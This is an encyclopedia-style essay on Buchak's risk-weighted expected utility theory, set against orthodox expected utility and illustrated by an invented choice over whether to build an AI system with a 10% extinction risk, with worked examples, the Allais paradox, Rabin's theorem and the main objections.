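# Risk-weighted expected utility and rational risk aversion about AI catastrophe

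## Probability, value and attitude to risk

Risk-weighted expected utility is a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak set it out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) as an alternative to expected utility theory, the prevailing account, which weights each possible outcome in proportion to its probability. Buchak's theory allows a rational person to give worse outcomes more weight than that. The difference affects how much danger it is rational to accept from advanced AI, which carries a modest chance of a terrible outcome and a large chance of a very good one.

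Suppose Ruth and Daniel must advise on whether to build a powerful AI system. They agree that building it carries a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of a world much better than the present one. They also agree on how good each outcome would be and how good the world would be without the system. Yet Daniel would build it and Ruth would not. Further research might change their shared estimate of 10%, but it could not settle their disagreement about whether to build the system if the risk is 10%.

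### Three inputs to a choice

Probability is how likely each outcome is under each option. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, on a scale where equal differences matter equally. Most accounts of rational choice use only these two. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds attitude to risk, which is how far a person will accept a chance of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better.

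Public arguments about AI tend not to separate probability, value and attitude to risk. Some are plainly about probability. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that predictions of AI doom "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*), and he rejects the numbers behind them as unscientific. At the other extreme, the researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability that AI wipes out humanity at 99.999999%, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. We don't need a theory of risk attitudes to explain why people that far apart on the probability disagree about what to do.

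The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the entrepreneur Elon Musk give roughly the same estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity. In 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10% or 20% and, according to TechRadar, added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". A year later Hinton said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk on 10% to 20%, which he also called a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

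Hinton and Musk have drawn very different conclusions from it. Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A year later he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). That same month he compared AI to a car that nobody would get into after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning (凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026). Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding. He also suggested that if a stop button for AI existed, people should perhaps not press it (凤凰网, *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足*, 2026).

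The evidence doesn't quite show that Hinton is cautious about risk and Musk is not. Almost anyone would refuse Hinton's car, even with no special dislike of risk, because a car ride is worth very little compared with a life. Musk expects AI to bring unprecedented abundance for everyone, so he may value the good outcome more highly than Hinton does. According to 凤凰网, he also told The Economist that he sees no way of stopping AI, and someone who believes that is not really choosing whether to build it. His stated reason for not pressing the button is that abundance is the most likely result. That is true on his own figures, but it doesn't settle how much the remaining 10% to 20% should count.

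Ruth and Daniel are invented, so we can hold their probabilities and utilities fixed by stipulation and examine what remains. We also stipulate that both accept the 10% as a known probability, so the example does not involve ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of unknown probabilities.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and lasting tyranny

They must also define the outcomes in the same way, because usage varies. *Extinction* here means human extinction: no people are left, and none will come after. An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for instance as a remnant that can never rebuild.

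*Lasting tyranny* is permanent rule by a few over everyone else. It would be an existential catastrophe if it closed off most of what humanity could otherwise have become, even though everyone alive at the time might survive. How it ranks against extinction is an open question, because a person might think a dull and orderly tyranny much better than extinction and a cruel one much worse.

These distinctions affect how to read published estimates of AI risk. Nolan quotes Hinton as giving a range in 2025 for the chance that AI systems "will take over". 凤凰网 reports that the range in his 2026 interview was for extinction within the next few decades. Takeover might lead to extinction, but it might also leave people alive and powerless, and those two futures need not have the same utility. In the case of Ruth and Daniel, the only bad outcome is extinction.

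### Utility and expected utility

The table gives their shared view of the choice. The numbers are invented for illustration, and none is an estimate of anything.

| Outcome | Probability if they build | Probability if they do not build | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| World without the system | 0% | 100% | 85 |
| Much better world | 90% | 0% | 100 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Building has an expected utility of (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 100) = 90. Not building has an expected utility of 85, because the table gives it only one possible outcome. This is a large simplification, since the world has other dangers. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore builds, and with these utilities would do so at any chance of extinction below 15%.

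Setting the utility of extinction at zero is a convention. It does not mean that extinction is neutral or that nothing could be worse, and a sufficiently bad tyranny would have negative utility on the same scale. Adding 7 to every utility, or doubling them all, would not change the ranking of the options.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities can change which option has the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* shows this with a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Suppose carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The ranking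 of Ruth and Daniel's options by expected utility would also reverse if the world without the system had utility 95 instead of 85. So to agree on "how good each outcome would be", they have to agree on how far apart the outcomes are as well as which is better.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what utility measures. Classic utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took it to be pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly treat it as a measure of preference, and the philosopher John Broome treats it as a measure of what is objectively better. On any of these readings, a person's utilities can depend on how well things go for everyone and not only for themselves, as Ruth's and Daniel's do.

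### Caution about goods and caution about utility

Expected utility theory allows a great deal of one kind of caution. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which makes it worth 10,000 on average. He argued that it would be sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats, but not for a pauper. The first 9,000 ducats would transform the pauper's life, and the next 11,000 would do less for him. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility: each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before.

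The same reasoning covers life-years. A patient might prefer ten more years for certain to a treatment with an even chance of 24 years and an even chance of immediate death. The treatment offers twelve years on average, but the patient can reasonably refuse it if the later years would add much less than the first ten. It covers the benefits of AI too. A world a hundred times richer than ours is presumably not a hundred times better, and this is one way to arrive at a figure as high as 85 for a world without the system. (Training AI systems to treat money and computing power in this way, so that they prefer $40 for sure to an even chance of $100, is the proposal that Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, defend, and it is a different question from how cautious people should be about AI.)

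Expected utility theory allows for caution only through the utilities assigned to outcomes. An expected utility maximiser must be indifferent between 50 units of utility for certain and a coin-flip between 0 and 100, and must take the coin-flip if the better prize rises to 101. On the orthodox view, an outcome's utility already reflects everything that makes it bad, so giving a bad outcome extra weight would count its badness twice.

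People seem to turn down gambles for two different reasons. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, describes two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy several cups, each as much as the last, but will not give up a guaranteed cup without the prospect of a very large gain. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between none and two. Diminishing marginal utility describes the first drinker well. Expected utility theory can fit the second drinker only by assuming that the second cup adds less than the first, which contradicts the drinker's own account.

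There is also evidence that diminishing marginal utility cannot explain the caution people ordinarily show. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* draws on a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose a person would turn down a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. This caution seems mild, but if she maximises expected utility, and each extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before, she must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Hardly anyone has that second preference, so a utility curve that accounts for people's refusal of small bets implies far too much caution about large ones.

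### Why the disagreement remains

Buchak points out that under expected utility theory, two people who agree on the values of the outcomes and on the probabilities must rank every gamble the same way. Ruth and Daniel agree on both but rank building differently. An orthodox theorist can therefore either call Ruth irrational, since 90 is more than 85, or deny that she and Daniel really agree about utility.

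How plausible the denial is depends on what one takes utilities to be. Constructivists hold that a person's preferences define her utilities. On that view, Ruth's refusal to build shows that the world without the system has a utility above 90 for her, whatever she told Daniel. Realists hold that utility corresponds to something in its own right, such as the strength of a person's desire for an outcome, and many of them think she can know it independently of her choices. On that view, Ruth can be correct when she reports 85, and the figure above 90 then misdescribes her. Her one choice about AI will not decide between these readings, but a wider set of choices might. A utility function fitted to one refusal also commits her to preferences about other gambles, and she may not have those preferences, as Rabin's result illustrates.

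Another orthodox reply includes the risk in the description of the outcome. Someone who gambles and loses ends up with nothing and also regrets having passed up a sure thing, which is worse than just having nothing. This often works well for money but badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to feel the regret. Ruth could still hold, as perhaps some people do, that extinction through a gamble people chose to take is worse than extinction through bad luck. But if she thinks so and Daniel does not, they disagree about utility, and the example assumed that they agree about it.

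Buchak explains the difference between Ruth and Daniel as one of strategy. Knowing what one wants and how likely each option is to deliver it does not yet determine what to choose. A person must also decide how to trade a guarantee of something fairly good against a chance of something better. Ruth gives priority to what happens if things go badly. She puts extinction at 10%, as Daniel does, and thinks it no worse than he does, so she is not a pessimist. Expected utility theorists hold that the only correct way to make the trade is to go by the average utility, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks more than one way is rational, and represents each person's way with a risk function, which turns probabilities into weights.

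## The theory of risk-weighted expected utility

We add the risk function by making a small change to the expected utility calculation. This change is easiest to see if we first write expected utility in a less familiar but equivalent form.

### Expected utility as a sum of gains

Buchak uses the example of a trip to the beach. The trip would have a utility of 2 if the weather is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (a 40% chance) and 6 if it is hot (a 40% chance). The usual method gives an expected utility of (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4.

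The other method starts from the worst case. The trip has a utility of at least 2 whatever the weather. The day has an 80% chance of being warm or hot, which adds at least 1, and a 40% chance of being hot, which adds another 3. Weighting each gain by its probability gives 2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3), which is 4 again.

Buchak's theory uses the second method with the same utilities and probabilities, but applies the risk function to the probability of each gain. With the risk function r(p) = p², the 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and the 40% chance a weight of 0.16. The trip's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is then 2 + (0.64 × 1) + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12. The guaranteed 2 still counts in full, so the drop from 4 to 3.12 comes entirely from giving less weight to the uncertain gains.

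### The formula and the risk function

Suppose an option has n possible outcomes, ordered from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Let P₂ be the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. Then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

and a rational person chooses the option with the highest REU, using her own risk function.

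The risk function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, so an impossible gain gets no weight and a certain gain gets full weight. In her Precis, Buchak also requires that r never fall as the probability rises. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) has stricter conditions, requiring r to be continuous and always rise with the probability. Any increase in the chance of a gain then increases its weight, and a tiny change in probability cannot make the weight jump. The risk functions in the examples here meet the stricter conditions, except where noted.

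If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility written the second way, so an expected utility maximiser is one kind of REU maximiser.

Squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. A gain with a 90% chance keeps nine-tenths of its weight under expected utility theory, one with a 50% chance keeps half, and one with a 10% chance keeps a tenth. A risk function with this shape is convex, and Buchak calls a person who has one *risk-avoidant*. With a concave function, such as the square root of p, the weights are larger than the probabilities and the beach trip is worth 4.79. Buchak calls that attitude *risk-inclined*. In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) points out that a function may also be convex over one range and concave over another. The function p² is common in examples because it makes the arithmetic easy, but nothing in the theory favours it over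 other convex functions.

The shape of the risk function can reverse a decision. Buchak compares a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, to a start-up that might fail (utility 1), succeed amazingly (utility 7) or do something in between. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser slightly prefers it. Its REU is 3.10 for someone who squares the probabilities, who therefore prefers the job, and 4.88 for someone who takes their square roots, who prefers the start-up.

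We can also write REU as an ordinary weighted average of utilities, with weights that differ from the probabilities. As Easwaran explains, the weight on an outcome is r applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus r applied to the probability of doing better. For the beach trip with r(p) = p², the weights are 0.36 for cold, 0.48 for warm and 0.16 for hot. Warm and hot weather are equally likely, but warm gets three times the weight because it ranks lower. Economists call theories with this feature rank-dependent.

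The person thinks the chance of cold weather is 20%, and 0.36 is the weight she gives that chance. If she liked cold days best, because the beach is empty, the same 20% would get a weight of only 0.04.

### The choice about AI

Suppose that in the invented example, Daniel's risk function is r(p) = p and Ruth's is r(p) = p². Daniel values building at its expected utility of 90. Ruth starts from extinction's utility of 0 and weights the 90% chance of gaining 100 by 0.9² = 0.81, so she values building at 81. Both value not building at a certain 85, so only Daniel builds.

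Ruth does not have to be extremely cautious to reach this result. Any risk function that gives a 90% chance a weight below 0.85 leads to the same choice. For functions that raise p to a fixed power, any power above about 1.54 is enough.

Ruth gives extinction a weight of 0.19 in her decision, nearly twice the 10% probability she assigns to it. An expected utility maximiser who believed that the chance of extinction was 19% would also value building at 81. Good evidence that the chance is 10% would persuade that person to build, but it would not change Ruth's decision because she already believes the chance is 10%.

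The calculation treats "a much better world" as a single outcome, although some versions of that world would be better than others. This makes no difference in expected utility theory as long as 100 is the right average, but it matters in REU theory because r applies to the probabilities of final outcomes, not of further gambles, as Buchak (2017) explains in *Replies to Commentators*. Suppose that 100 stands for an even chance of 80 and 120. Daniel still values building at 90. Ruth now has a 90% chance of gaining at least 80 and a 45% chance of gaining another 40, so her value for building drops to (0.81 × 80) + (0.2025 × 40) = 72.9. If the 85 likewise stands for an even chance of 65 and 105, her value for not building drops to 75. She still would not build, but the margin shrinks from 4 to about 2.

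### Rescaling and dominance

Two properties of REU matter for arguments about extinction. The first, which it shares with expected utility, is that rescaling all the utilities never changes which option ranks highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this rescaling to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose Ruth doubles all her utilities and then subtracts 100. Extinction moves from 0 to −100, the world without the system moves from 85 to 70, and the much better world stays at 100. Building now has an REU of −100 + (0.81 × 200) = 62, which is still less than 70. Giving extinction a negative utility therefore does not by itself make Ruth more cautious.

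The second property is that REU respects *stochastic dominance*. If, for every level of utility, one option is at least as likely as another to reach that level or higher, REU never ranks the first option below the second. This is because r never gives a higher probability a lower weight. If r always rises with probability, REU ranks the first option strictly higher whenever it is also more likely to reach some level.

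For example, suppose engineers cut the chance that building causes extinction from 10% to 5%, and the chance of the much better world rises by the same amount. Ruth's value for building rises from 81 to 90.25, and no permissible risk function could make it fall. Differences in risk function affect a choice only when each option has the better chance of reaching some level of utility. In Ruth and Daniel's original choice, building is more likely to reach 100, and not building is more likely to reach 85.

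### The Allais choices

A single refusal like Ruth's could still come from unusual utilities. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no utilities can reconcile with expected utility theory. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets, with these prizes:

| Gamble | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
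| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

When people choose between A and B and, separately, between C and D, many pick A and D. They prefer the sure $1 million to B, but they also prefer D's 10% chance of $5 million to C's 11% chance of $1 million.

Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $1 million be 1 and the utility of $5 million be x. (We can choose the first two values because rescaling utilities doesn't change preferences.) An expected utility maximiser prefers D to C only if 0.1x is more than 0.11, so x must be above 1.1. She prefers A to B only if 1 is more than 0.89 + 0.1x, so x must be below 1.1. She therefore can't have both preferences.

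With r(p) = p², any x between about 1.21 and 2.99 fits both choices. D has an REU of 0.01x and C has an REU of 0.0121, so D is better if x is above 1.21. B offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of the further gain to $5 million, so its REU is 0.9801 + 0.01(x − 1), which is less than A's REU of 1 if x is below 2.99. Buchak originally used x = 2 as her example, and later wrote that this is probably too high for most people. If utility rises with the logarithm of total wealth, for instance, someone who starts with $50,000 has an x of about 1.5, which also fits.

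The safer gamble in each pair raises the chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point, from 99% to 100% with A and from 10% to 11% with C. Expected utility theory must give these improvements equal weight. With r(p) = p², the first has a weight of 0.0199 and the second 0.0021, so the step to certainty matters more than nine times as much. People give similar reasons for their choices. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so they might as well try for the bigger prize, but choosing B risks losing a million that A guarantees.

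The pattern violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the 89 tickets in the last column pay the same in both gambles, so Savage held that they should not affect the choice. Buchak rejects the principle, and philosophers dispute whether a rational person can reject it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the Allais pattern to most people, but the studies that Buchak discusses found it in a large minority. Fehr-Duda and Epper report that researchers have replicated it many times, with small and large prizes, both real and hypothetical. In two experiments that Kenneth MacCrimmon published in 1968, about 40% of subjects made the Allais choices. When subjects saw the reasoning for those choices next to the orthodox reasoning, 80% in one experiment and 50% in the other picked the Allais reasoning as more logical. In 2003 Adam Oliver offered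 health outcomes instead of money, and 14 of his 38 subjects showed the pattern. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two seemed to be judging gains and losses from a shifting starting point, and three mixed the two. Making the Allais choices is therefore weak evidence that a particular person has a convex risk function.

A million dollars is also not a final outcome, since it might buy a happy life or a house with lead in the soil. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg therefore represented each prize as a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 or 2. Once the curves had a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function that raises p to a power could fit the pattern. Buchak replies that the curves should be lopsided, because a new millionaire's life will very likely go well but has a small chance of going badly. With lopsided curves and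 an x of 1.3, r(p) = p² fits the pattern at spreads of up to about 0.17. She also replies that people who answer Allais's question treat the prizes as final. That seems enough to save the Allais choices as an example of sensible reasoning that expected utility theory cannot represent. It is less help to someone applying REU to a real decision, who has to work out what the money, or the better world, might lead to.

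### Quiggin's theory, maximin and diminishing marginal utility

The economist John Quiggin published a theory of the same form in 1982 under the name "anticipated utility", and economists now usually call it rank-dependent utility. Easwaran describes the two theories as formally identical, but Quiggin's is about how people do choose and Buchak's is about how it is rational to choose. Buchak writes in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that they also differ in how they treat probability. Economists' models of this kind typically use either objective probabilities or personal ones that do not add up as probabilities should, while hers uses a person's own degrees of belief and requires them to obey the ordinary rules of probability. Because it uses degrees of belief, her theory suits decisions with no record of past frequencies.

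Buchak also proved that a person's preferences determine her probabilities and risk function uniquely, and her utilities up to rescaling, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms weaker than those of expected utility theory. This answers part of the constructivist's worry about Ruth. Even if utilities only summarise preferences, we could distinguish Ruth's attitude to risk from her utilities, given a large enough set of her choices. If those choices included the Allais pattern, for instance, no assignment of utilities could represent her as an expected utility maximiser.

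*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best. It corresponds to a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1, which the stricter conditions on r exclude. Someone who follows maximin would refuse to build the AI system even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. Ruth would build it, because at that probability she values building at almost 100. The maximin follower is also indifferent between a 1% and a 50% chance of extinction, since the worst case is the same, even though the 1% chance is clearly better. Easwaran shows how to keep maximin's priority for the worst case without this defect, by letting r grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. When two options have the same worst case, someone with this kind of risk function still compares their other outcomes, and so prefers the 1% chance of extinction.

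Diminishing marginal utility is harder to tell apart from a convex risk function, because both make people cautious about money. Ignoring any other money they have, Anna and Beth might each value a coin-flip between £100 and nothing at £25. Anna maximises expected utility, and her utility is the square root of the number of pounds she has. Beth's utility is the number of pounds, and her risk function is r(p) = p². If each is guaranteed £900 and the coin decides whether she gets another £100, Anna values the coin-flip at about £49, because her utility curve is nearly straight over that range. Beth still values it at £25. A person can be cautious in both ways, and someone with Anna's utilities and Beth's risk function would value the original coin-flip at only £6.25.

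### Rabin's theorem and small bets

Rabin's theorem, like Anna's case, depends on a utility curve being nearly straight over a short stretch. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves the theorem for any utility curve that never gets steeper as wealth increases. It applies, for example, to the person discussed earlier who always refuses a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110.

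Her refusal means that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is therefore worth at most ten-elevenths as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. If she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least one-eleventh with every further $210. Once she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Even an unlimited prize then adds only a limited amount of utility, and by Rabin's calculation losing $1,000 would outweigh it.

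A risk function seems to avoid this result. If every dollar is worth the same to Beth, she values the small bet at −100 + (0.25 × 210) = −47.5, so she refuses it however rich she is. But she accepts a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining more than $3,000. Buchak therefore counts the theorem in favour of REU.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, doubts that the theorem is so damaging to expected utility theory as an account of one person's preferences at one time. The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, so she must refuse it now both at her actual wealth and on the supposition that she is far richer. Armendt might turn down the bet, but he says he would take it if he had another $100,000. In a version of the theorem with a weaker premise, someone who refuses to risk $100 for $105 at every level of wealth up to $350,000 must, at $340,000,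 refuse to risk $4,000 for $635,670. Armendt thinks that even this range probably includes levels of wealth at which the person would accept the small bet. He claims only that Rabin's theorem does not refute the idea that utility curves explain all of an individual's caution, not that the idea is true.

Later research gives further reasons not to base the case for REU on Rabin's argument. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) found experimentally that people's refusals violate expected utility theory. But they attributed the refusals to reference dependence, meaning that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and found no contribution from probability weighting. REU does not include reference points. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many rivals of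 expected utility theory.

Beth's risk function explains why she would refuse the $100 and $110 coin-flip only if she considers the bet apart from the other uncertainties in her life. This can be a problem for REU because few people's wealth is certain. Suppose Beth thinks her future wealth is equally likely to be anywhere between nothing and $1 million. Adding the bet then raises her REU by almost $5, which is the bet's full average gain, so she should accept it. The bet is so small next to her other risks that it barely affects which of her possible futures are the bad ones.

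Armendt also asks why a person should have the same risk function for every decision. Under REU, if the probabilities are the same, a gamble between gaining and losing 10 units of utility gets the same weights as a gamble between gaining and losing a billion. He asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second. On Buchak's theory, Ruth cannot use r(p) = p² for human extinction and r(p) = p for everything else. If she gives a 90% chance of a much better world a weight of 0.81, she has to give the same weight to a 90% chance of a good lunch.

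## Whether it is rational to give worse outcomes extra weight

Armendt asks whether one risk function should cover every decision. Other critics go further and say that r(p) = p is the only risk function a rational person may use. If they are right, Ruth makes a mistake when she refuses to build.

### Buchak's case

Buchak starts from the idea that being rational means taking good means to your ends. Her case has roughly five steps:

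1. Rationality requires people to take good means to their ends, but leaves the ends up to them.
2. Under uncertainty, an option may serve a person's ends well in some possible states of the world and badly in others.
3. Utilities measure how well each outcome serves her ends, and probabilities measure how likely it is. Neither settles how much of a chance at a better best case she should give up for a better worst case.
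4. No other requirement of rationality settles this either, although some rule out particular answers. She must be consistent, for example, and must not choose an option that is worse in every state.
5. So more than one way of making the trade is rational.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who also reviewed *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak does not accuse expected utility maximisers of any error. Her opponents can accept the first three steps, so the dispute is mostly about the fourth.

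Ahmed illustrates the issue with a coin flip between winning and losing $1. Someone for whom every dollar is worth the same, and whose risk function is r(p) = p², values the bet at −50 cents. To make her indifferent to it, one would have to add either 67 cents to the losing side or $2 to the winning side. An expected utility maximiser has to value an extra dollar equally on either side. On Buchak's view, a person may care more about the losing side because it determines how bad the outcome can be.

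### The sure-thing principle

The best-known candidate for a further requirement is the sure-thing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a version for events you cannot influence. If you ought to choose an option supposing the event happens, and also supposing it does not, then you ought to choose it. Risk-avoidant people who maximise REU sometimes violate this principle.

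Ruth would do so in the following case, which again uses invented numbers. Engineers have designed an AI system that has a 20% chance of working. If they do not build it, the world stays at a utility of 85 for certain. If they build it and it does not work, the world also stays at 85. If it works, there is a 5% chance of extinction (utility 0) and a 95% chance of a much better world (utility 100).

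Overall, building carries a 1% chance of extinction, an 80% chance of no change and a 19% chance of the much better world. Ruth values building at (0.99² × 85) + (0.19² × 15) = 83.85, so she declines. But if she knew the design worked, she would value building at 0.95² × 100 = 90.25 and go ahead. If she knew it did not work, she would be indifferent. Daniel values building at 87 now and would value it at 95 if he knew the design worked, so he builds in both cases.

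Ruth's preference reverses because her weights depend on the whole gamble. A 95% chance of the much better world keeps 95% of its weight under r(p) = p², while a 19% chance keeps only 19%. The weight on extinction nearly doubles in both cases.

Buchak accepts only a weaker principle, on which an option is better if it is at least as good in every final state and better in some. Building fails that test because it is far worse than not building in the state where the design works and kills everyone. "The design works" groups this state with much better ones, and Buchak sees no reason for a preference that holds for the group to carry over to the whole decision.

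Ahmed thinks the reasons for accepting the weaker principle also support the stronger one. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to ticket Y. One bet gives you X if a coin lands heads, another gives you Y if it lands heads, and both give you the same thing on tails. It seems obvious that you should prefer the bet with X, but Buchak's theory allows you to prefer the bet with Y. Ruth does something similar if we replace the 20% chance with a coin toss, since she then values building at 84.19 and still declines.

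Cases like this are awkward for Buchak. She has to answer that what you get on tails can affect how much risk is worth taking on heads, because the two together determine the spread of the gamble's possible outcomes. Ahmed says this answer identifies the disagreement without showing what is wrong with the principle. That seems fair, but it also means the principle will not persuade anyone who already shares Buchak's view of gambles.

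### Paying to avoid free information

Preferences that reverse in this way can also cost a person something. Suppose the engineers can find out whether the design works before Ruth decides. She can listen to them for free, or pay one unit of utility to decide without hearing the result. Her decision tree has three branches:

| First step | What she hears | Her value for building | Her value for not building | What she then does |
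|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | The design works (20%) | 90.25 | 85 | Builds |
| Listen | The design does not work (80%) | 85 | 85 | Either |
| Pay 1 | Nothing | 82.85 | 84 | Does not build |

Ruth can predict that if she listens, she will build whenever the design works. That gives her the same gamble as building now, which she values at 83.85. Paying and then not building is worth 84, so she pays, while Daniel listens. But Ruth would have had 85 for certain if she had listened and then not built.

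Ahmed describes a tree of the same shape based on the Allais choices. An REU maximiser pays $1 to avoid learning something about the draw and ends up with $999,999. An expected utility maximiser who also initially prefers the sure $1 million gets the full amount.

How Ruth should act depends on how she treats her own future choices. Briggs sets out three models. A naive chooser picks whatever looks best at each step, so a naive Ruth would listen while planning not to build, then drop the plan on hearing that the design works. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it, which is why Ruth pays in the table. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so a resolute Ruth would listen for free and still not build after hearing that the design works, even though she would by then value building more.

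Buchak rejects naive choice and defends REU under the other two models. She argues that a sophisticated Ruth is not ignoring a better plan, because "listen, then don't build" isn't available to her if she knows she would not carry it out. Ahmed replies that it is available in the ordinary sense, since Ruth would do it if she wanted to. He compares her to a man who would like exactly one glass of wine but drinks none because he knows that after one he will want a second. The man's weakness of will makes him worse off, and Ahmed thinks REU makes Ruth worse off in the same way.

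Buchak also argues that hearing true information can be a bad risk. Suppose the design works but would cause extinction. Hearing that it works would raise Ruth's confidence in the much better world from 19% to 95%, and she would build. From her current point of view, that danger outweighs what she might gain by listening. Ahmed finds this strange, because Ruth knows she won't regret listening, whatever she hears. Buchak replies that neither point of view, before or after listening, is better than the other.

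This is a serious problem for a theory meant to guide decisions about AI, where people badly need to learn about the risks before they choose. It arises when news makes a gamble attractive without removing its worst outcome. Ruth would still greatly value some information. In her original choice, with a 10% chance of extinction, a perfect test of whether the system would cause extinction would raise the value of her position from 85 to 85 + (0.81 × 15) = 97.15.

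### Redescribing the outcomes

Another objection is that we do not need a new theory to represent Ruth. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. The general strategy, mentioned earlier, is to include the risk in the description of the outcome.

One way to do this is to multiply each outcome's utility by its REU weight divided by its probability. In Ruth's original choice, the much better world has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 0.81, so we lower its utility from 100 to 90 and redescribe it as "a much better world, reached by risking extinction". Building then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 = 81, the same as its REU for Ruth, so she also declines if she maximises expected utility.

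We can always find numbers that fit Ruth's refusal, but they may not describe anything she cares about. We could instead leave the much better world at 100 and lower extinction from 0 to −90, which also gives 81. We can't tell from her refusal whether the gamble makes the good outcome a little worse or the bad one much worse. She might say that it does neither, and that she just doesn't want to take the risk.

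The required feelings can also be very strong. Suppose someone makes the Allais choices, values $5 million 1.5 times as much as $1 million, and won't risk the sure million because it would be so bad to turn it down and end up with nothing. For her, that outcome must be worse than ordinarily having nothing by more than four times the value of the million. Some people might feel that way, but it is a lot to assume about everyone who makes these choices.

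There is also a technical problem. No option can guarantee "a much better world, reached by risking extinction", so we can't measure that outcome's utility in the usual way, by comparing a guarantee of it with gambles. And if we can add whatever we like to the descriptions of outcomes, expected utility theory no longer rules out any preferences.

But redescribing Ruth's outcomes doesn't give her a reason to build. If the new utilities are legitimate, her refusal is rational by orthodox standards too. She would also still pay to avoid the engineers' news, because redescribing her outcomes doesn't change what she does. Pettigrew's result therefore mainly affects whether we need REU to describe caution like hers. Whether we do depends on the earlier question of whether a person's preferences define her utilities.

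### Outcomes as whole futures

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) raise a problem about how outcomes are described. An option's REU can change when one outcome replaces several possible ones. With r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 has an REU of 5/9. If we replace the two lower outcomes with a single outcome worth their own REU, which is 1/4, the gamble's REU falls to 4/9. To apply the theory properly, we therefore have to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything the person cares about, which in practice means describing whole futures.

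The Allais pattern disappeared when Thoma and Weisberg replaced the prizes with bell curves, because no outcome was then certain. With a spread of 0.2, the "sure" million has an REU of about 0.887 and the riskier gamble about 0.900, so even a person who squares her probabilities takes the gamble.

Thoma and Weisberg add that ordinary people make the Allais choices, so a good explanation of those choices should not require people to have an unusual risk function or to be nearly certain how their lives will turn out. They already consider r(p) = p² extreme.

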